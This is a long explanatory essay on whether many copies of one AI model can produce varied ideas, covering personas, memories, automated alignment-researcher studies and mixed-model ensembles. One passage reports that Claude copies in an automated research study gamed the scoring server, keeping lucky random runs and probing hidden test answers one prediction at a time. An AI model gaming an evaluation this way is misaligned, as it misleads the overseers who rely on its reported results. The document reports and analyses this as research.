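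These results don't show how much a hundredth copy would add. For each creative task, Zhang and colleagues collected 30 answers in six lists of five. Even if all six lists had contained the same five answers, 83 per cent of the possible pairs would have consisted of two different answers, so the average similarity could look low when the set held only five ideas. Another of their tests is more reassuring. For questions with at least 20 known answers, they collected 100 answers in five lists of 20. Verbalized sampling produced more of the correct answers than the other prompts did, and nearly all its answers were correct. Research ideas may be harder to vary, since the model that Si and colleagues tested repeated itself even though it saw the titles of all its earlier ideas.

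### Rewording the request

Smaller changes to a prompt can also help. In their 2026 study of the hivemind evidence, Schaeffer and colleagues had 15 models write 50 metaphors on each of 12 topics, using a plain request and five reworded ones. Three of the reworded requests were for a "creative" metaphor, an original and memorable metaphor without clichés, and a metaphor inspired by an unexpected domain. In the fourth, they told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. In the fifth, they told it to consider what most language models would write and then take a different approach.

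Diversity was higher than with the plain request in 80 to 92 per cent of comparisons, depending on the wording. The poet prompt had the largest effect. The researchers measured effective rank, which estimates how many independent directions a set of embeddings spreads over. It rose from 17.4 to 28.9 on average within a single model, and from 43.7 to 120.2 for all 15 models together. Longer answers can't explain this, because the poet prompt produced the shortest answers.

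The number of ideas changed much less. A language model labelled the core idea of each answer, and the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99 with the poet prompt and to 3.97 with the instruction to differ from other models, increases that could be due to chance. The share of the most common idea did fall, from 48 per cent to 34 or 35 per cent under the strongest rewordings. The labels may have missed some new ideas, because the labelling model could not classify between 39 and 45 per cent of the answers to these prompts, up from 20 per cent. Schaeffer and colleagues did not test whether the reworded prompts affected quality.

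Rewording the prompt also has a limited effect when every copy gets the same new wording. If all the copies avoid the obvious answer, many of them may choose the same second one. Even with the strongest rewordings, about a third of the answers that could be classified shared a single idea.

### Giving each copy a persona

A laboratory could avoid this by giving each copy a different prompt. A persona prompt tells a copy to answer as a particular kind of person, usually in a line or short biography placed before the task. One copy might be a statistician who distrusts small samples and another an engineer who worries about cost. Software can combine professions, temperaments and backgrounds to produce thousands of these at almost no cost.

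The poet prompt made the most common idea less common, which shows that a persona can affect content as well as style. But every copy had the same persona, so this doesn't show how much a team of different personas would vary. Dong and Yakura came closer to testing that with their simulated participants, whose metaphors were still less diverse than people's.

Zhang and colleagues also used personas to simulate conversations in which one person tries to persuade another to donate to charity. They gave the model the persona of each real participant. The simulated donations were more like the real ones when the model listed several possible replies at each turn and the software picked one than when the model was prompted in the ordinary way. Both methods used the same personas, so the personas alone had not brought out all the variety the model could produce.

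A persona may also do little to change an agent's conclusions, as Alizadeh and colleagues found when they described the researcher as an opponent of immigration. Changing how a copy works may do more than giving it a persona. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that sampling with a mixture of thinking languages raises the limit on a model's diversity and covers more cultural knowledge and values.

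When copies' judgements are pooled, personas help only if they make the copies err on different questions, and none of these experiments measured that. Varied wording is poor evidence of different errors, because the copies Bertalanič and Fortuna tested wrote different programs that mostly passed and failed the same tests. A proper test would give the same questions to copies without personas and to copies with different personas, then compare the two groups' accuracy and error correlation.

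Personas would have to reduce the error correlation between copies substantially to make much difference. Reducing it from Chen's figure of 0.80 to 0.70 would raise the ceiling on the effective number of copies only from 1.25 to 1.43. If the personas also raised each copy's error variance by 14 per cent, the average of a large team's answers would be no more accurate than before. To match the ceiling of about 2.4 for different models in Chen's study, personas would have to lower the correlation to 0.42.

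### Rewarding variety in training

Developers can also try to prevent the narrowing during post-training. The training methods that Banayeeanzade and colleagues list include one by Tianjian Li and colleagues (2025) that rewards diversity and quality together.

A simple reward shows how this can work. Suppose a model writes ten equally good answers to a request, seven with idea A and one each with B, C and D. Each answer's reward is its quality score multiplied by the share of the other nine answers that contain a different idea. An answer with idea A then gets a third of its quality score, while the other three get their full scores. Training makes B, C and D more likely until no idea has an advantage. A nonsensical answer with a quality score of zero gets no reward, however unusual it is.

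Such a reward lowers the average quality of answers when the ideas differ in quality. Suppose there are only two ideas, with qualities of 1 and 0.6. Training would settle where both receive the same reward, with the better idea in 62.5 per cent of answers and the worse one in 37.5 per cent. Average quality would then be 0.85, compared with 1 if every answer gave the better idea. That may be worthwhile for a laboratory that tries many ideas and keeps the best, but not for one that uses the first answer it gets.

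Variety also matters for training. Reinforcement learning makes a model's more successful attempts more likely, so progress stalls when all the attempts are versions of one solution. *PRISM* (2026) describes a way to train a model so that a sampling control brings out several different correct answers. In mathematics and programming, this method kept solutions diverse during reinforcement learning, whereas models that started from standard fine-tuning converged on fewer solutions.

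### Hidden ideas and missing ones

A good prompt can recover much of the variety that post-training hides. Zhang and colleagues compared the diversity of poems written by successive versions of Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion weights. The untuned model had a diversity score of 45.4 per cent. With direct requests, the score fell to 20.8 per cent after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8 per cent after preference optimization. With a prompting method called verbalized sampling, it stayed at around 30 per cent, about two-thirds of the original level.

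Bringing out such alternatives can help a search a great deal. Suppose a copy proposes a certain idea once in 10,000 attempts, and a better prompt raises this to once in 100. If a hundred copies each try once, the chance that at least one proposes the idea rises from 1 to 63 per cent, though somebody still has to recognise the idea's value.

Prompts of this kind help less when the copies vote on an answer. If a model assigns the highest probability to a wrong answer, asking it for five answers with probabilities may put the right one on the list, but with a low probability. Adding up the copies' probabilities would then favour the same wrong answer as before.

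Asking copies for variety cannot give them knowledge that the weights lack. Telling a copy that it is a chemist may make it use chemistry it would otherwise have left out, but the instruction adds no new chemistry. If the training data omitted a reaction and the model cannot work it out from what it knows, every copy will miss it, whatever persona it is given. Giving a copy a paper that describes the reaction would supply the missing knowledge.

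## Do different assignments, contexts and memories make identical copies diverge?

Besides giving copies different personas, a laboratory can give them different work. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested this with nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 on an open research problem. Copies that chose their own approach gradually settled on similar ones, but giving each copy its own short, vague direction was enough to keep their approaches different.

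### Nine copies, one problem

The problem was weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. It stands in for a future in which people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The teacher, a Qwen model with half a billion weights, judged which of two chat replies people would prefer and made many mistakes. The student, a Qwen model with 4 billion weights, had to learn the task without seeing any correct answers.

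Wen and colleagues scored each method by the performance gap it recovered:

(student's score − teacher's score) / (score of a student trained on correct answers − teacher's score).

Suppose the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time and a student trained on correct answers is right 80 per cent of the time. A method that brings the student to 75 per cent recovers 15 points of the 20-point gap, or 0.75 of it.

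Each copy proposed ideas, wrote code and ran experiments in its own workspace. It could post findings on a shared forum and download the other copies' code, and a remote server scored its predictions on test examples with hidden answers. One team of nine received no directions. According to Clark in *Import AI 454*, each copy in the other team got a different direction that was "very ambiguous and short", such as combining weak-to-strong supervision with another known technique. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), one copy was told to use tools for examining a model's internal workings, and another to think about giving some training examples more weight than others.

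The directed team recovered 0.97 of the gap in five days, which took 800 hours of work across the nine copies and cost about $18,000. Two of the researchers had earlier spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 0.23 at best. The undirected team improved more slowly and stopped at a little under 0.7. Thinking alike therefore held the undirected copies back considerably, but they still recovered almost three times as much as the researchers had.

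### How the researchers measured entropy collapse

Entropy collapse occurs when parallel workers drift on to a few approaches and leave the rest unexplored. To track it, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families of methods, such as data filtering, combining several models, and self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. At each step, they computed the entropy of the mix of families across the copies still at work, using the same formula as for the effective number of ideas but with base-2 logarithms. Raising 2 to the power of this entropy, which is measured in bits, gives the effective number of families. Nine copies working on nine different families have an entropy of 3.17 bits. If seven work on self-training and the other two each work on a different family, the entropy is 0.99 bits, equivalent to about two equally common families.

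The undirected copies soon concentrated on a few families of methods, especially self-training, while the directed copies stayed spread out. Both teams used a shared forum, so reading each other's findings was not enough by itself to make the copies converge. The measure is coarse because it treats two copies as doing the same thing even when they use quite different kinds of self-training.

### Limits of the April result

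Wen and colleagues ran only one team in each condition. They estimated the uncertainty in the entropy by resampling the copies within a team, which doesn't show how much a second team would have differed from the first. The directions also both sent the copies to different places and gave each copy a hint about what might work. A third team whose members all received the same hint would have helped to separate these effects.

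The copies also gamed the score. Some trained from many random starting points and kept the luckiest result. Others worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. Anthropic reports that the researchers caught and disqualified such entries. But the copies could submit as many predictions as they liked, so even honest work was partly tuned to the test. The results on new tasks are therefore more informative. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in programming. The second method the researchers tested on them recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made programming worse.

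The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It raised the score by half a point, which could be due to chance. Anthropic describes this as the copies' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues list it at 0.78, well below the best method's 0.97. The trial shows that methods that work on small models may not transfer, but it gives little evidence of how the best method would have done.

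### Can the copies write their own directions?

During development, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific research ideas before any experiments began. The pool was heavily skewed towards a few directions such as self-training, much like the work of the undirected copies. Extra rounds of sampling, checking and debate reduced the skew but did not remove it. Many ideas also sounded sensible but failed in practice, and copies that committed to them wasted computing power. The team made much less progress with these specific ideas than with vague directions, although the trials were informal and the researchers did not repeat them at full scale.

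A laboratory can therefore assign copies to different methods, as Kitcher's scientists divide themselves, but somebody has to come up with a good range of methods, and Claude did this poorly. Clark considers setting the directions the only meaningful contribution people still made to the research, and asks when models will be able to do it well.

Wen and colleagues ask whether such a team needs research taste at all, or "just diversity". If good taste means choosing directions that turn out well, a team can replace some of it by trying many directions and keeping the one with the best score. Anthropic similarly suggests that the volume of ideas might make up for a lack of taste. This works only if the laboratory can run many experiments and trusts the score. Each training run in the April study took less than two hours. A laboratory that can run a thousand trials can include unlikely ideas,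 but if each trial takes weeks and it can run only ten, it has to choose which ideas to test.

### The August study

Four months later, a second study from Anthropic found no benefit from directions. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave teams of five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 one of ten kinds of bad behaviour to reduce in a small open model. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (requests worded to get round a model's refusals). Each method could train the model for about 30 minutes on one processor. The score combined three to five tests and was zero if the model failed to improve on even one of them.

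Before a team started, four other agents wrote it a survey of published methods. The five copies then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They shared a forum and a leaderboard, and each kept a file of notes on what it had tried.

The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who could spend up to eight hours on each idea. These ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours, and on all seven the copies' best method scored higher than the best human idea. The comparison favoured the copies, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the copies' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts.

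Chen and colleagues tested human guidance by comparing 30 runs that each started from one human idea with 30 runs in which the copies chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. However, all five copies in a guided team received the same idea, so the comparison doesn't test whether it helps to send copies in different directions.

A smaller experiment on jailbreaks compared seven teams with no human idea, seven in which all the copies shared one idea, and seven in which each copy had a different one. The teams with no human idea had the highest average score, but the differences were small enough that they could be due to chance.

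Different ideas made the teams more varied at first. Chen and colleagues sorted the methods into eight families and computed the entropy of the families over each stretch of eleven consecutive methods. Entropy began at 1.9 bits with five different ideas (equivalent to about 3.7 equally common families) and 1.5 bits with one shared idea (about 2.8 families). This difference disappeared within about 20 methods, or roughly four per copy. In the second half of the runs, all three types of team were near 0.4 bits, equivalent to 1.3 families.

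### Why the two studies disagree

The April result may partly be luck, because it comes from one run per condition. Chen and colleagues warn that in another comparison of this kind, repeating a condition can change the score by more than the gaps of up to 12 percentage points between conditions. The comparison with seven teams per condition is much better evidence, although it used a single problem and could have missed a small benefit.

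The directions also differed in how specific they were. In April, a copy received a loose theme. In August, a copy received a complete proposal, with instructions to build it faithfully, improve it, and drop it if something else clearly worked better. A copy can finish testing a specific proposal quickly and then has little reason not to join the leaders, but a broad theme may keep it occupied for days.

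In August, the unguided copies had more to start from because they had all read the same survey of earlier work. Human ideas may have added little to that survey. On deception, the best human idea and the copies' best method both worked mainly by training the model to give the same honest answer under pressure as without it.

The problems may also have differed in how much variety helped. In April, methods as different as filtering the training examples and randomly changing the weights to find better ones all scored well above the human baseline. If one family of methods is clearly best for jailbreaks, a team that settles on it early loses little. The newer model may also have been better at recovering from a poor start. The experiments changed all these things together, so they cannot show which mattered.

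### What convergence cost

The August teams converged on most of the other problems too. Anthropic notes that the copies mostly settled on methods favoured in the research literature and then improved them over many attempts. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and on power seeking, 95 per cent used preference optimization. But on two problems the copies changed their main training method about halfway through, when another began to work better.

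A team's score had no clear relation to how widely it explored. Teams had reached about 80 per cent of their final score after the first quarter of a run, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the early, more varied phase was the productive one. But almost any search finds its easiest improvements first, and average diversity fell only slightly over the runs.

Forbidding the obvious methods is a better test of whether convergence hurt the results. In two further runs, the researchers accepted a proposal only if a judge model with web access rated it surprising. The copies achieved 34 per cent of the possible improvement on sycophancy, up from 23 per cent, and 41 per cent on power seeking, the same as before. In separate simulated conversations, the unusual method was much safer on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. One run per problem is too few to tell whether novelty helps.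 The runs do show that the copies could produce workable alternatives they had not been choosing, so at least part of the convergence came from their preferences rather than a lack of ideas.

### Do different memories change a copy?

The copies in the August study kept separate notes for up to two days and still converged, though they all read the same leaderboard throughout. In other experiments, memories had a clearer effect on individual agents.

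*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society of fifty agents that had personas and memories but no set goal. The researchers gave the agents personality tests and then swapped memories between them. One agent had an authoritarian persona and scored very differently from the rest. When it kept its persona but received an ordinary agent's memories, it scored between the two agents' original results, as did an ordinary agent given the authoritarian agent's memories. In another trial, swapping two agents' memories and conversations before the simulation resumed changed how they behaved afterward.

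An agent's history can therefore change its later behaviour even though its weights stay the same. However, the experiment measured personality, and agents with different personalities may still get the same questions wrong.

Memory can also narrow what an agent produces. *MemBubble* (2026) finds that when an assistant stores a user's preferences from past conversations, its answers to open-ended requests become less varied. The size of the loss depends on the memory system, the length of the history and how much of it the assistant retrieves. This is a problem for one user with one assistant, but a team of copies could cover more ideas as a whole if each copy's memory confined it to a different small set, as in the earlier example of ten models with different favourites. If all the copies store the same lessons, the team becomes narrower too.

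### Shared notes

The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes how designers of AI teams moved from separate memories to shared ones. Agents with separate memories duplicated each other's work, and each had only part of the information about the overall task. Shared memory reduced the duplication and made planning, handing over work and reaching agreement easier. Easier agreement helps when copies are dividing up a defined task, but in a search it may lead them to stop exploring too soon.

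Both Anthropic studies suggest that sharing helps on balance. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum and leaderboard from a sycophancy run, the team's best result fell from 23 to 17 per cent of the possible improvement, though this was also a single run. Wen and colleagues tried three ways of sharing findings and got the best results by placing all of them in each copy's own workspace, where it could browse and find things it would not have known to search for. Neither comparison measured whether sharing made the copies' ideas more alike. A laboratory could gain from sharing and still keep ideas varied if it shared results freely but kept each copy on its own theme, which is close to what the directed team did in April.

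Removing agents' memory made their wording more varied but the meaning of what they wrote less varied, both within a run and between runs, in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026). One likely reason is that an agent with no record of earlier work cannot tell when it is repeating it. Increasing the number of agents from one to ten also made the wording more varied, but did not consistently make the meaning more varied. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) attributes the narrowing of ideas in groups to who communicates with whom, rather than to how faithfully agents keep to their personas.

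### Different evidence, same reasoning

Copies given different data, documents or tools may still reason in the same way about what they learn. Suppose a hundred copies estimate how much a new training method helps. A shared habit of analysis typically shifts each estimate by 3 points, and chance variation in the data typically shifts it by 4, so a single estimate is typically wrong by 5 points (3² + 4² = 5²). Averaging the estimates doesn't reduce this error if all the copies analyse the same data. If each copy has its own data, the error of the average falls to about 3.03 points, almost all of it from the shared habit.

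The error correlation (ρ) between copies with separate data is 9/25, or 0.36. If each copy had four times as much data, the error from the data would halve to 2 points and the correlation would rise to 9/13, or 0.69. Each copy would be more accurate, but the copies' mistakes would be more alike, because a larger share of the remaining error would come from the shared habit.

In the finance experiment described earlier, giving each run of GPT-5.2 a different year of trades would have made the estimates of market efficiency vary more, but all the runs would probably still have fitted straight-line trends.

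Experience can sometimes change how a copy reasons as well as what evidence it has. A copy that has noted how a few extreme values once spoiled a result may remove such values next time, while a copy without the note leaves them in. But a copy must notice the problem before it can write the note, and it uses the same weights as every other copy to do so. If all the copies misread failed experiments in the same way, they will record the same wrong lesson even if their experiments differ.

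A laboratory could test whether different histories produce different judgement by letting copies work separately for some weeks, then giving them all the same new questions, with the same evidence and known answers. If their errors were less correlated than those of fresh copies, and their accuracy had not fallen, their separate experience would have made them better at checking one another. The exchange of memories in the simulated society came close to this design, but it used a personality test instead of questions with right answers.

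### Training the copies further

A more drastic step is to train each copy on its own work. This would change each copy's weights, so the laboratory would have a team of different but closely related models instead of identical copies.

A fairly small amount of training can change a model's behaviour a great deal. In the August study, copies of Claude Sonnet 5 looked for training data to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Training on about 2,400 examples closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. The study measured the model's behaviour, not which research problems it understands, so the effect on shared blind spots could be much smaller.

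In the earlier figures for error correlation, models from the same family failed together less often than copies of one model did. This is some indirect evidence that retraining copies would reduce their shared errors. But models in a family usually also differ in size or original training, so a few weeks of extra training on different tasks would probably not reduce shared errors as much.

The extra training could even make the retrained models more alike again. If a laboratory rewarded all of them by the same standard, they could learn the same rewarded habits, much as some separately developed models became more similar after instruction tuning. Because the models would have different weights, the laboratory would also have to check each one for new faults, and an instruction that corrected one model's bad habit might not work on the others.

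## Do mixed teams of models beat many copies of the best one?

A laboratory that wants different weights can add existing models that were trained differently instead of retraining its copies. Such a model shares fewer mistakes with the laboratory's best model than a copy would, but it usually makes more mistakes overall. In tests by Bertalanič and Fortuna, for example, a mixed team gave more varied answers than copies of Qwen but got fewer right on one set of questions. A mixed team therefore does better only if the new model is accurate enough and somebody can tell which member is right when they disagree.

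### A dispute over mixing

In 2024, Junlin Wang and colleagues proposed mixture-of-agents, in which several models, the proposers, each answer a question, and another model, the summarizer, uses their answers to write a better one. The method often gave more reliable answers than a single stronger model. In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025), Wenzhe Li and colleagues showed that a summarizer can also do well with several answers from the single best model instead of answers from different models, and that a weak proposer can make the result worse.

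In *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble*, Yichi Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches. They gave eight models five prompts each and treated every combination of model and prompt as a proposer. One kind of team had the best proposer from each of several models, and the other had all five proposers from the most accurate model. They then repeated the comparison without the strongest model in the pool. The table shows the summarizer's accuracy in per cent.

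| Test | Different models | Best model, five prompts | Chosen to suit the summarizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 58.0 | 34.9 | 65.4 |
| AIME, strongest model removed | 56.2 | 33.2 | 63.2 |
| CLadder (cause and effect) | 75.7 | 78.6 | 81.2 |
| CLadder, strongest model removed | 76.0 | 79.3 | 80.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 73.7 | 72.2 | 73.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, strongest model removed | 68.7 | 66.4 | 71.1 |

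Mixed teams did better than copies of the best model in four of the six comparisons, but only the difference on AIME was large. On AIME, the best model's five answers tended to be all correct or all wrong, so on many questions the summarizer had no correct answer to work from. The models in this experiment, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are old and answered without step-by-step reasoning, so the size of the AIME gap may be different for newer models.

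For the last column, Zhang and colleagues built the team one proposer at a time, each time choosing the model that most improved the summarizer's answers on questions with known solutions. This method beat both simpler rules in every comparison, though by only 0.1 points in one. Choosing a team of five this way took about 16,000 runs of the summarizer. A team of proposers chosen because they disagreed with each other scored only 68.3 per cent on MMLU-Pro, nearly four points below the five answers from the best model, even though the selection rule excluded proposers with less than 40 per cent accuracy.

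### When a second model helps

Suppose model A answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and the laboratory can add model B, model C or a second copy of A. Model B answers 75 correctly, including 7 of the 20 that A misses. Model C answers 60 correctly, including 4 of those 20. Both B and C have an error correlation with A of a little over 0.4, close to Chen's figure for different models. At Chen's correlation of 0.80 for copies, the second copy of A would answer about 3 of those 20 correctly.

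If both members are right, or both are wrong, it makes no difference whose answer the team uses. If only one is right, somebody has to pick between them. The table shows how the number of questions the team gets right depends on how often the picker chooses correctly in those cases.

| Added to model A | Picker right 50% of the time | Picker right 80% of the time | Picker always right |
|---|---|---|---|
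| Second copy of A | 80.0 | 81.9 | 83.2 |
| Model B (75 correct) | 77.5 | 83.2 | 87.0 |
| Model C (60 correct) | 70.0 | 78.4 | 84.0 |

With a picker that is right 80 per cent of the time, adding B is better than adding another copy of A, but adding C is worse than using A alone. C has the right answer for only 4 of A's mistakes, and it gives the picker 24 chances to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. C therefore helps only if the picker is right more than 24 times in 28, or 86 per cent of the time. For B, the threshold is 12 in 19, or 63 per cent.

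With a perfect picker, even C becomes worth slightly more than a second copy of A, because C's wrong answers do no harm. A laboratory that can test a program or check a proof can therefore use much weaker partners than one that has to rely on judgement.

### Two different agents against sixteen identical ones

In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) make the best-known recent claim for mixed teams, reporting that two diverse agents can match or exceed sixteen identical ones. Their agents ran on three open models of similar size (Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) and took seven tests of mathematics, logic, common sense and factual knowledge. Teams of 2, 4, 8, 12 or 16 agents either voted once or debated for four rounds.

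In the experiment, some teams used one model with a different persona for each agent, some used different models without personas, and some used both different models and different personas. The table gives the voting results, averaged over the tests.

| Team | Agents needed to match 16 identical ones | Accuracy at that size | Best accuracy at any size |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, same prompt | 16 | 65.3% | 65.5% |
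| One model, different personas | 8 | 65.4% | 66.0% |
| Different models, same prompt | 4 | 67.3% | 71.5% |
| Different models and personas | 2 | 67.7% | 76.9% |

Adding more identical agents stopped improving accuracy after about four. Giving the agents different personas but the same model raised the best accuracy by half a point, while using different models without personas raised it by six points. Adding personas to the different models raised it by another five points, though the experiment does not show why. The two agents that matched sixteen differed in both model and persona. The exact figures are uncertain, because another table in the paper lists an average of 72.5 per cent, instead of 67.7, for pairs with different models and personas.

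Yang and colleagues' score for sixteen identical agents is an average of three teams, one for each model, so part of the mixed team's advantage comes from including the weakest model in that average. They published separate results for each model on one test, Formal Logic. With sixteen agents and no personas, the mixed team scored 50.0 per cent and the best single-model team 44.4. With personas, sixteen copies of Llama scored 54.8 per cent and the mixed team 54.0. Across all five team sizes, the mixed team with personas ranged from 1.6 points behind the best single-model team to 4.0 points ahead. One question on this test is worth 0.8 points, so these differences amount to a handful of answers.

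The paper also reports that a mixed team of eight agents with personas scored 14.3 points higher after debate than the best single-model team. But debate had made the Qwen and Llama teams much worse, which left Mistral's team as the best of these, with 38.9 per cent. Eight Llama agents scored 52.4 per cent when they voted and 35.7 per cent after they debated. The mixed team's 53.2 per cent after debate is less than a point above the Llama team's score from voting, which also takes far less computing.

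The largest effect of personas also needs caution. On the same test, sixteen identical agents running GPT-5-mini scored 6 per cent by voting, and sixteen with different personas scored 49 per cent. Random guessing on a four-choice test gives 25 per cent, so the identical agents probably failed to give usable answers with the default prompt, and the personas may only have fixed that problem.

### What the channel count measures

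Yang and colleagues explain their results with the effective channel count, the number of non-redundant sources of information in a team's answers. They estimate it with K*, the Vendi score of the agents' written reasoning, which has its minimum value of 1 when all the agents write the same thing.

More accurate teams had higher K* overall, but K* was not a reliable guide to which kind of variety was useful. On ARC, a set of school science questions, personas raised K* from 1.20 to 1.35 but raised accuracy by only 0.2 points when the agents voted. Different models raised K* less, to 1.25, but raised accuracy by 2.5 points. A persona can raise K* by changing how an agent writes about a problem, even if the agent still gets the same problems wrong.

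The researchers found a closer link between K* and accuracy when they calculated K* from the correct agents alone. A laboratory could not use this version on a new problem, because it would need to know which agents were correct. Some of the link is also built into the measure, because K* calculated this way cannot exceed the number of correct agents, so a team with more of them can score higher.

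The paper's mathematics supports a narrower conclusion than its experiments suggest. One bound states that a team can't learn more about an answer than there is to know, which is true of any team. Another rests on a simplified model in which the missing evidence consists of separate pieces. Each channel reveals any given piece with probability α, independently of the other channels. After K channels, the expected share of the uncertainty that remains is at most

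(1 − α)<sup>K</sup>.

If α is 0.3, at most 70 per cent remains after one channel, 49 per cent after two and 17 per cent after five. This shows why each further channel adds less than the one before. But the model assumes the channels are independent, so it can't prove that agents with different weights supply more of them than copies do. The theorem also concerns the true number of channels, which may differ from K*. And it covers only the information a team has, but a team can have the right information and still vote for the wrong answer.

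### Holding ability fixed

A mixed team's performance depends on how strong its models are, so it doesn't by itself show whether their variety helps. In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, Donghwan Kim (2026) tried to separate the effects of strength and variety. He tested 30 models on questions from MMLU-Pro, formed all 4,060 possible teams of three, and compared each team's majority vote with its best member.

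Every team contained at least one model that was right on some questions the best member got wrong, yet the vote beat the best member in only 9.98 per cent of teams. This figure is low partly because the best member was picked in hindsight, and the model with the highest score is often a little lucky. When Kim picked the best member using half of the questions and compared it with the vote on the other half, the vote did better in 18.7 per cent of teams. The teams included every combination of strong and weak models, so most were poor matches. The result therefore does not rule out gains for a carefully chosen team, but it does show that adding models at random usually hurts.

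Teams whose members disagreed more often tended to gain less from voting, with a rank correlation of −0.67. Disagreement was largely a sign of low ability, because weak models disagree with strong ones by being wrong, so this correlation doesn't show that diversity is harmful. After Kim adjusted for the accuracy of each team's best member and the team's average accuracy, the correlation became +0.29, but this positive result was not stable when he changed the pool of models or the method of adjustment.

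In nearly all of his checks, among teams of similar ability, those whose members failed together less often gained more from voting. The correlation between shared failures and the gain was −0.43 in the main analysis and ranged from about −0.2 to −0.6 in other analyses. It was weakest on hard questions, where a laboratory would most want help. Shared failures were also a poor predictor of which teams would beat their best member, scoring only 0.60 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

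A carefully chosen mix of models can beat copies of the best one when the available models are similar, as the 11 small models in *Which Models Work Well Together?* were. Three samples from the best model, combined by majority vote, averaged 71.9 per cent on the seven main tests. Averaging the probabilities that different models gave to each answer scored 70.0 per cent with three models picked at random and 74.8 per cent with the three most accurate.

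Using three good models instead of one added nearly three points, much more than the small gain from also choosing them to be different. On four of the seven tests, the selection method chose the same three models as accuracy alone would have. On six further tests, the three most accurate models beat repeated samples of the best one by two points, and selecting for difference added only another 0.3. Some of the advantage over copies may come from the method of combining answers, because the copies' votes were counted without regard to each copy's confidence. The strongest models in the study also tended to resemble each other, which limits how much variety a laboratory can get without accepting a weaker model.

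### Separating a better answer from a different one

A summarizer that reads answers from several models may improve because one answer is good, not because the answers differ. *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?* (Kim, October 2026) separated these effects using 200 questions from FRAMES. The summarizer, always GPT-5.6 Luna, answered alone, with one model's answer, with that answer repeated three times, or with answers from three different models. Kim tested a weaker set of models and a stronger set (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.7 and Sonnet 5.5). The figures are the percentage of questions the summarizer answered correctly.

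| What the summarizer saw | Weaker models | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| No other answer | 46.5 | 46.5 |
| One answer | 45.2 | 55.3 |
| The same answer three times | 38.8 | 58.7 |
| Three models' answers | 41.5 | 62.0 |

With the weaker models, the summarizer did best alone. With the stronger ones, the full team gained 15.5 points, of which 8.8 came from seeing a single answer from a better model and 6.7 from the other two answers. Three different answers added only 3.3 points more than one answer repeated three times.

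The choice of comparison can make a small benefit from mixing models look large. In a separate test with pairs of models on MultiHopRAG, which requires combining facts from several news articles, two different answers scored 9.3 points higher than a repeated answer but only 1.0 point higher than a single answer, a difference that could be due to chance. They scored slightly lower than no answer at all. Most of the apparent benefit of mixing came from the harm done by repetition.

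In an exploratory analysis of the FRAMES results, when one of the weaker models gave a wrong answer, showing it three times instead of once lowered the summarizer's accuracy by 8.7 points. The summarizer seems to have treated the repetition as evidence for the answer. Copies that share a blind spot could mislead a reader in the same way, because their shared errors can look like independent agreement.

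None of these comparisons includes the best of the three models working alone. In an earlier run with a different setup, Gemini 3.8 Flash alone answered 61.5 per cent of the FRAMES questions correctly, Grok 4.7 answered 52.0 per cent and Sonnet 5.5 answered 50.0 per cent. The different setup makes the comparison rough, but the full team's 62.0 per cent is only half a point higher than Gemini's score. A laboratory that knew Gemini was the best of the three could have achieved about the same accuracy with one call instead of four.

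### The price of picking badly

A team of software agents can have much more combined ability than it is able to use. *Diversity Empowers Intelligence* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) studied agents that try to fix real faults in published code. On SWE-Bench Lite, a set of 300 such faults, the best agent in one open-source group fixed 27.3 per cent. The group as a whole fixed 54.3 per cent, counting every fault that at least one agent fixed, because the agents succeeded on quite different faults.

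To choose among the proposed fixes, the researchers had a language model read the description of the fault and the code before and after each change. The model explained what the change did, checked for conflicts with other code, and scored it from 1 to 10. Choosing the highest-scoring fix raised the success rate by 7 percentage points to 34.3 per cent, compared with the 27-point gain that perfect selection would have achieved.

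These agents were far weaker than today's, and they differed mainly in their tools and procedures. Some reproduced the fault and ran the code before proposing a fix, while others never ran the code. A laboratory could give copies of one model procedures that differ this much, so the result is not evidence that different weights were necessary. It does suggest that better tests can be worth more than additional agents, since a perfect test would have nearly doubled the best agent's success rate in this group.

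A summarizer can lose information even when the models it summarizes don't disagree. In another of Kim's FRAMES experiments, three copies of one model each read a different set of documents and gave an answer. The summarizer was right 47.2 per cent of the time with only their answers and 65.6 per cent with all the documents. With both, it scored 65.7 per cent, so the copies' work added almost nothing. On MultiHopRAG, adding the answers to the documents lowered the summarizer's score from 91.0 per cent to 80.7 per cent. Teams that pass on conclusions without the evidence behind them may therefore do worse than one model that reads everything, as long as the material fits in its context.

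### Mixing at the frontier

The clearest gains from mixing come from small models of similar ability. A laboratory that has just trained the strongest model in the world may have no comparable model to pair with it until a competitor catches up. The laboratory may also be unwilling to send unreleased research to a competitor's system.

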